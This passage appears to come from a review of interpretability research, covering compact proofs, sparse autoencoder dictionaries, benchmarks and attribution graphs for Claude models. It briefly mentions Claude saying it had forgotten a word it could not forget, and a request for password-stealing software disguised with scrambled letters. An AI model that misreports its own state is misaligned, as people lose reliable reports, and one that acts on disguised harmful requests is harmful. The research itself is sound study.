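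They tried this on transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest, which it copies to the output. The researchers trained 151 of these networks and wrote 102 different proof strategies. Four of them show the trade-off:

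| What the proof relies on | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The same, and how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified descriptions of two of the paths | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because, for these networks, success on certain simpler sequences guarantees success on all the others. To cover the sequence 5, 20, 9, 12, the proof only has to check sequences made from the largest number (20), the last number (12) and at most one of the others. The third proof needs even less computation because it treats every number well below the largest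 as if it were as harmful as the worst of them.

The results support using proofs as a measure of understanding. Shorter proofs generally left less of the network's behaviour unexplained. With the same kind of proof, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely.

Small errors are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. A simplified description of a matrix is always slightly wrong, and a network multiplies many matrices together. In practice the errors seldom add up in the most damaging way, but researchers have to assume in the proof that they do unless they can explain why they don't. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

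The score therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For the same simplified description, a clever way of bounding the errors gave a proven accuracy of 63.3%, while a cruder one gave about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. That would give up the certainty of a proof, but it may be the only way to score explanations of networks with many layers.

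### What the proofs settled about groups

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the dispute over $S_5$. They concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, had not worked out how the neurons would carry out the matrix multiplication.

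In the new account, each circuit is built around a small set of vectors that the group's matrices only rearrange. In the main case for $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The circuit has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. Each neuron has the properties both earlier teams noticed, and together the neurons produce a score that depends only on how a possible answer differs from the right one.

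This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. A full circuit for the first needs 25 neurons, because its smallest suitable set has five vectors, while the second needs 100 because its smallest suitable set has ten.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each:

| Proof based on | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
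|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The coset account | 0% | not given |
| The new account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% average comes from sharply split results. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks with no guarantee lacked some of the structure that the new account requires. For instance, some had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without such a known defect, the average was 91.7%.

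The new account is therefore the best supported, but only for about half of the networks. All the networks show the properties that the earlier teams described, so these properties are not enough to explain how a network gets its answers. The coset account's bound of 0% is only weak evidence against it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The method was most useful for exposing gaps, since they learned that they did not understand half of the networks by trying and failing to prove something about them.

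Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues (2024) found a fast way to prove a bound on the error of networks that do modular arithmetic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any method, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. It cites a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues as another use of compact proofs.

### When many explanations fit

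Clock and Pizza are algorithms used by different networks, and the group accounts turned out to describe different aspects of the same neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether one network could have several conflicting explanations that all pass the usual tests.

They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

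Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 perfect matches between these algorithms and the network's neurons, including some for each algorithm. In each match, changing a value inside the algorithm always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network, so two different algorithms passed a demanding test in the same network.

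Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. The circuits also only had to work alone, and many would probably fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to the name circuit. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why. The automatic searches that found many equally good circuits in language models suggest that the problem persists there.

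One reply is to insist on a unique explanation and look for stricter tests. Choosing the simplest candidate is not enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and a circuit with one extra neuron is not obviously wrong. Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of test and requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including why it leaves out the parts it does. They are not sure that uniqueness is achievable, and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

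The other reply is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. On this view, it does not matter which of two algorithms the XOR network "really" uses if both correctly predict what happens when someone changes it. This is reasonable when researchers have a definite purpose and can test whether the explanation serves it. But they have to choose the tests carefully, because explanations that make the same predictions about an intact network can make different predictions about an altered one. For example, the Clock and the Pizza both predict that an intact network will add correctly, but only the Pizza predicts which sums the network will get wrong when it is left with a single circle.

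## Feature dictionaries, and how they fare on specific tasks

The researchers who explained how a network performs modular addition knew what the network had learned to do and could run it on every possible input. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so feature-focused researchers start from the model's activations. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the activations into features, and then describe what each feature responds to. They hope the resulting catalogue, often called a dictionary, will help answer whatever questions people ask later.

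### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. An SAE tries to recover the set from many examples of such sums. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

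Here $F$ is the number of features, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training sets $b$ and all the $e_i$, $c_i$ and $d_i$.

In the earlier example of three features sharing a plane, an ideal SAE would have the three feature directions as its dictionary. When only one feature is present, the encoder would set the other two readings to zero, and the decoder would rebuild the vector exactly.

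Accurate rebuilding is not enough, because an SAE could achieve it by using thousands of meaningless directions at once. The training objective therefore also penalises the total strength of the active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, an SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling every direction and halving every strength.

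The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature is present with strength $a$ and its direction has length 1. The SAE then minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best value of $f$ is $a - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore underestimates every feature it detects by $\lambda/2$ and misses any feature weaker than that. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) avoided shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They kept only the $k$ strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, so training minimised only the reconstruction error.

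Neither reconstruction nor sparsity measures whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with an entry for every possible vector could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature. It would get the best possible score without explaining anything.

### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team extracted understandable features from a single-layer language model. The obvious worry was that the method would fail on models people use. Eight months later, in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

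They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract features there. The training text contained no images and no conversations in the format of Claude's chats.

One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

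A more impressive feature responded to errors in code. It activated when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling was in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs. Forcing it to a high value on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Forcing it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made Claude give the result the code would have produced without the error.

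Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including one that added only by calling another function. When the researchers forced this feature to be active on code that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude said that the function returned the sum and that the answer was 3.

These interventions are good evidence because Templeton and colleagues based their descriptions on texts where the features were active, then tested the descriptions on texts where the features were inactive, so a wrong description could easily have failed. But they often forced features to values several times higher than any the model produces itself, so the tests show more clearly what a feature can do to Claude's output than what it normally does.

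The researchers also looked for features that mattered when the model was running normally. For the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", they switched off each active feature and measured the change in Claude's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two most important features represented sadness and a wish to be alone. The most active features were less informative, and included one that responded to "be" in "want to be". A list of the features active on a prompt is therefore a poor guide to which ones the model uses, which is one reason researchers later linked features into graphs.

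### How Anthropic measured success

The basic measures were reconstruction and sparsity. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate once in 10 million tokens. By this standard, 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million usable features.

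They then tested whether descriptions fitted the features. For four features with simple meanings, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 examples of each matched the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always matched, and weak ones less often. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

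The researchers had picked those four because they were easy to describe, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were better for features. Most features also did not duplicate a neuron. For 82% of the sampled features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

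These tests mostly check whether the concept is present when the feature is active, so a description that is too broad can pass. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A standard automatic method gives the description "the word stop" a high score. That description is true whenever the feature is active, but it wrongly predicts that the feature will also activate on "stop sign".

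To find out whether a feature misses texts that fit its description, researchers have to collect such texts and check whether the feature responds. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to do fairly, particularly for abstract features, and offered only a basic check of their Golden Gate Bridge feature. Gao and colleagues tried a method that needs less compute and describes features as short patterns of words. For one feature, 97% of the pattern's predictions were right, and the pattern matched 56% of the feature's activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

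### Missing features

A dictionary of good features can still leave out most of what a model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often people write about it. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion live features. This is awkward for safety work, because dangerous behaviour may be rare in the training text.

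A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for a New York City feature would not find one.

A dictionary's contents also depend on its size. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Some features seem to disappear. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that only seven of 22 listed safety-related features from the smallest dictionary have some version in the largest. This is one reader's informal count, but if larger dictionaries only added detail to smaller ones, nearly all 22 should have reappeared.

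Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features was quite likely orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

### How 98% of the loss can be 10% of the compute

Reconstruction error treats every part of an activation alike, although some parts matter far more to the model's output than others. Researchers therefore also measure loss recovered. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and see how much its predictions suffer:

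$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when researchers set the activations to zero. A score of 100% means the reconstruction does not increase the loss.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss. They also calculated that training a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

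Both figures can be true because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model. Gao and colleagues do not give the losses behind the two figures, but some invented numbers show how they fit together. Suppose the normal loss is 1.50, the loss with the reconstruction is 1.68, and the loss with zeros is 11.70. Then

$$\frac{11.70 - 1.68}{11.70 - 1.50} = \frac{10.02}{10.20} \approx 98.2\%$$

The reconstruction has raised the loss by 12%. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example of Greenblatt's standard, a model with a loss 12% higher needs only

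$$1.12^{-1/0.05} = 1.12^{-20} \approx 10\%$$

of the compute. Most of the 98.2% comes from beating a model that has lost nearly all information about the text. Against a less disastrous baseline, with a loss of 3.00, the same SAE would score 88%.

The compute figure is a much better guide to how far a dictionary is from capturing a model, though it does not mean that GPT-4 becomes one-tenth as capable, since abilities do not rise in proportion to compute. Greenblatt's standard requires an explanation good enough to match 90% of the training compute, and this dictionary reached 10% before anyone had described any of its features. Errors in the descriptions could only make the match worse. The reconstruction also replaced the activations at just one point, and GPT-4's own weights computed everything before and after that point.

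A larger dictionary should do better, but perhaps only up to a limit. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and it includes an error term that does not shrink as features are added. With 32 active features per token, this term is about 20% of the variation in the activations. They suggest that it could be noise or structure that a sum of sparse features cannot capture. The limit is an extrapolation, because the formula describes only the dictionary sizes they tested.

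### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A good score means little if an untrained network gets it too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on copies with random weights, then scored both sets of SAEs in the usual way.

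Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, and a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of its activity. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new texts were ones that activated the feature. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Loss recovered differed, but only because it is meaningless for a random network, whose predictions are useless with or without the reconstruction.

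In a control version, the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the descriptions then scored little better than chance. In the random networks, by contrast, a word starts from the same vector each time, so a feature for "bridge" can exist because the word recurs in the text, even if the network has learned nothing about bridges.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. In random networks, features in every layer responded to only one or a few words. The usual scores don't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe and so can score well.

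The result means that an average description score cannot show how many features are like the one for code errors, which responds to quite different mistakes in several programming languages. It is not a reason to dismiss such features. The problem varies with the model. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and Anthropic's 2023 study had found a clear difference in its one-layer model. SAEs had also found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in untrained ones. Heap and colleagues recommend running a random baseline every time, which would show researchers whether the scores distinguish a trained network from a random one in their own case.

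### The name task as a test for dictionaries

When researchers already understand a task, they can check whether a dictionary contains the features the model is known to need for it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) did this with the name task in GPT-2 Small.

They began by building a dictionary from the known answer. Three facts determine how the circuit handles a sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first. For each possible value of each fact, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The activation for a sentence with Mary as the right answer and John as the repeated name is then roughly

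$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{answer = Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated = John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

The model's answer can be changed from Mary to Anna by subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the one for Anna. More than 80% of the time, edits like this produced the same answer as inserting real activations from a sentence about Anna. Three features per activation were enough to support the task.

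Makelov and colleagues used this as a benchmark for SAEs. At each point in the circuit, they trained one set of SAEs on sentences from the name task and another on ordinary web text. They then tested whether the model could still do the task using the SAEs' reconstructions, whether changing a few features could edit a fact, and whether the features had clear meanings.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction supports the task | Features changed to edit a fact |
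|---|---|---|
| Built from the known facts | Very well | One swapped for another |
| SAE trained on the task | Noticeably worse | Up to 6, with partial success |
| SAE trained on web text | Worse still | Often 32 or more |

In the editing test, a search program could pick whichever features brought each sentence's activation closest to the target, so the test did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the features. The SAEs trained on web text did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with their directions frozen at random values. The comparison slightly favours the frozen SAEs, because their encoders were trained on these same sentences, but it is still a poor result for dictionaries meant to work on any task.

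The web-text SAEs did better on interpretability. Many of their features clearly related to the names and their order, and these features were consistent with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the attention heads. Someone reading the features would have learned true things about the circuit but would have struggled to use them to control it.

One experiment suggests that a dictionary can miss a feature that matters because training favours features with longer vectors. The queries of one Name Mover Head contain both the right name and the repeated one, and removing either affects the output about equally. Yet the SAEs trained on the task learned clear features for many of the right names and hardly any for the repeated ones. The vectors for the right names are slightly longer, so leaving them out adds more reconstruction error. When Makelov and colleagues artificially shortened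 those vectors, SAEs learned features for more of the repeated names.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs in this study were not the best possible, because they had not tuned them exhaustively. A later paper by Makelov alone is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024), so at least part of the gap may come from how the first SAEs were trained. The benchmark also depends on people having picked the right three facts. A dictionary that divided the task differently could look worse than it was, though the search program should have reduced this problem.

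### Dictionaries against probes

A more practical use of features is to detect whether a concept is present in a model's activations. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to find one direction for one concept. An SAE provides millions of ready-made directions. If these match the model's own concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and work better on unfamiliar inputs.

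Templeton and colleagues found some early evidence for this. They built simple probes by subtracting the activations on one or a few negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and steering Claude with them usually failed, even where SAE features worked. They warned that the comparison covered only a few cases with very little data.

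Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions that should have favoured SAEs: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based classifiers won on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods a researcher could choose from gave no consistent advantage.

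Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

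The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent that choosing better features from the same dictionary could not have recovered. Partly because of these results, the team decided to work less on SAEs and later proposed judging interpretability by its uses.

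### The MIB benchmark

Each of these studies used its own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, with separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding features. Its tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Researchers can submit methods to be scored on a hidden test set.

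The circuit track compares search methods by testing circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. A faithfulness of 1 again means that a circuit matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes, so they gave each its own score. With $f(C_k)$ as the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections, the scores are

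$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The first, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. The second, the circuit–model distance, increases with any departure from the model, so lower is better. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at almost every size and another's have 0.9. The first method has the better performance ratio, 1.5 to 0.9, but the worse distance, 0.5 to 0.1. The second method is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

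The best methods in this track either used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters or trained a mask that selects which connections to keep. Mueller and colleagues also tested methods on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, so they could count how many of the right connections each method found.

The feature track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9. Researchers write down a simple procedure for the task with this result as a variable. They then replace the values of the features that supposedly hold it with those from another prompt. If the features are the right ones, the model's answer should change exactly as the procedure's answer does when the variable is changed in the same way.

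Distributed alignment search did best, which is not surprising because it learns the relevant directions from examples of the variable being tested. SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector, used unchanged. Mueller and colleagues call these numbers neurons, although many belong to the residual stream and are not the hidden units of an MLP. The superposition hypothesis gives little reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to mean anything, and SAEs are meant to find something better, so this comparison is more damaging to them than the one with distributed alignment search.

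The BlackboxNLP workshop hosted a community competition based on MIB later in 2025. Entrants improved the circuit scores by combining several search methods, and improved the feature scores by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the activations. These methods were fitted to the tasks, so the gains do not resolve the doubts about general dictionaries.

### What each approach can find

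The task tests all start with something researchers already know to look for, which is where a dictionary is least useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues centre their defence of SAEs on this point in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They accept that other methods may be better at detecting or changing a concept people can name in advance. But they argue that SAEs are valuable because they can suggest concepts nobody had thought of, and that the negative results mostly concern work with known concepts.

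Templeton and colleagues had made much the same case. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though a transformer cannot forget text that is still in its context. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When they strengthened it, Claude gave the word and said that it could not really forget it. A probe for deception might also have been useful, but they would not have thought to build one for inner conflict.

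They also cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a simple representation of which squares were black and which were white. The model instead represented which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. A method that did not start from people's idea of the board would have avoided this mistake.

Task-focused research can miss such things for years because researchers study only the behaviours they select. Repeating it for each new task also takes a lot of work, because every task needs its own prompts and experiments, whereas researchers can search a trained dictionary for any number of concepts with a few prompts.

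A task study is much easier to refute than a dictionary. Wang and colleagues described a procedure for choosing names, and others could write sentences on which the procedure fails and check whether GPT-2 Small fails on them too. With a dictionary, it is harder to say what would count as a refutation. A missing feature for a London borough may mean that the dictionary is too small, and a feature that splits into eleven in a larger dictionary may mean that the larger one is more precise. Templeton and colleagues admit that they have no independent standard for the right set of features, and that the training objective is only a proxy for what they want.

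A dictionary and a circuit also explain different things. People can use the feature for code errors to see that Claude has recognised a mistake in many kinds of text, but not how Claude recognised it. The name circuit shows the steps, but only for a very narrow set of sentences. Neither amounts to model-level understanding, and even a complete dictionary would need an account of how features in one layer produce those in the next. Some researchers have tried to provide that account, while others have gone back to cataloguing neurons.

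Peng and colleagues offer a good defence against using the probing results to judge SAEs in general, but they do not address everything those studies found. If a reconstruction loses information about harmful intent, someone exploring the dictionary without a target may miss it too. The same is true of features that are not learned in training because they are slightly smaller than their neighbours. A concept found in a dictionary also remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on prompts chosen to prove it wrong, as task-focused researchers do.

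SAEs used for discovery should also be compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEs on some discovery problems, such as finding misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets. The SAEs found them, but when the researchers later tried simple methods without SAEs, those worked about as well.

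## Claude's computation traced one prompt at a time

A dictionary of features does not show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these links on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method produces an attribution graph. This diagram runs from the words of the prompt to the model's next word and shows which features influenced which in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

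### Building a model that people can trace

The first step is to replace the model's MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations at one point, so it does not show what an MLP did to them. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $k$, the replacement for the MLP output of layer $\ell$ is

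$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where $W^{k \to \ell}$ contains the directions that layer $k$'s features write to layer $\ell$.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. When a model strengthens one concept over many layers, separate transcoders for each layer represent it as a chain of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one chain had seven steps of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The longer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph omits. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

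Ameisen and colleagues tested the transcoder as a replacement for every MLP at once. In an 18-layer research model, the version with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so very easy words did not inflate the result. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose 30-million-feature transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

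The replacement model picks a different word from the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream fixed at their values from that run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because a bad dictionary would match just as well with larger error terms.

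With these values fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The input to a target feature $t$, before the threshold that decides whether it activates, is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of a source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that strength adds to the target without passing through another feature. Suppose a Dallas feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, a feature for states has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.2, and an error term adds 0.6. The input to the Texas feature is then 2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 3. The Dallas feature supplies two-thirds of this input, and the error term, which nobody can interpret, supplies a fifth.

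Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links. The researchers estimate how much each node (a feature, input word or error term) influences the answer through all the paths leading from it, then remove the nodes with the least influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. They then group related features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

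Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph for this prompt contained both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and a memorised link between the two cities.

In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which raised the score of "Austin" directly and through features that promote saying "Austin". The word "capital" contributed through features that promote naming a capital. The Dallas features also had direct links to the Austin ones.

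The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength, a stronger change than switching it off. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin", but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Claude then gave other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Claude gave completions that were not capitals.

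They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and looked for California features. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. Some swaps involving places other than US states also worked, but required a stronger intervention.

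Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

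The explanation shows that the Dallas features activate the Texas features, but not how the model stores or retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. They suspect such features regulate confidence but do not know why these features are so common.

In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

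### What fixed attention and error terms leave out

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". This is the interesting part, and researchers already understood it from their work on induction heads.

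Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Claude picked option B, 1945, as the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it copied the letter from the right option, but not how it recognised that option as right. The name task would probably have this problem too, because its S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend. A graph could show the model copying "Mary" without showing how it chose between the names.

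Error terms cause a different kind of gap because they feed into later features but have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in words with scrambled letters and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

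A graph also leaves out inactive features, and sometimes these matter most. Claude's features for being unable to answer are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to notice that the unable-to-answer features are inactive. They discovered this by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

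Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and they say the rate is hard to measure precisely. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and even those explain only a small fraction of what happened in the model.

Some of the successes did reveal things that would have been hard to guess. After Claude read the first line of a rhyming couplet ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Claude write a different line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

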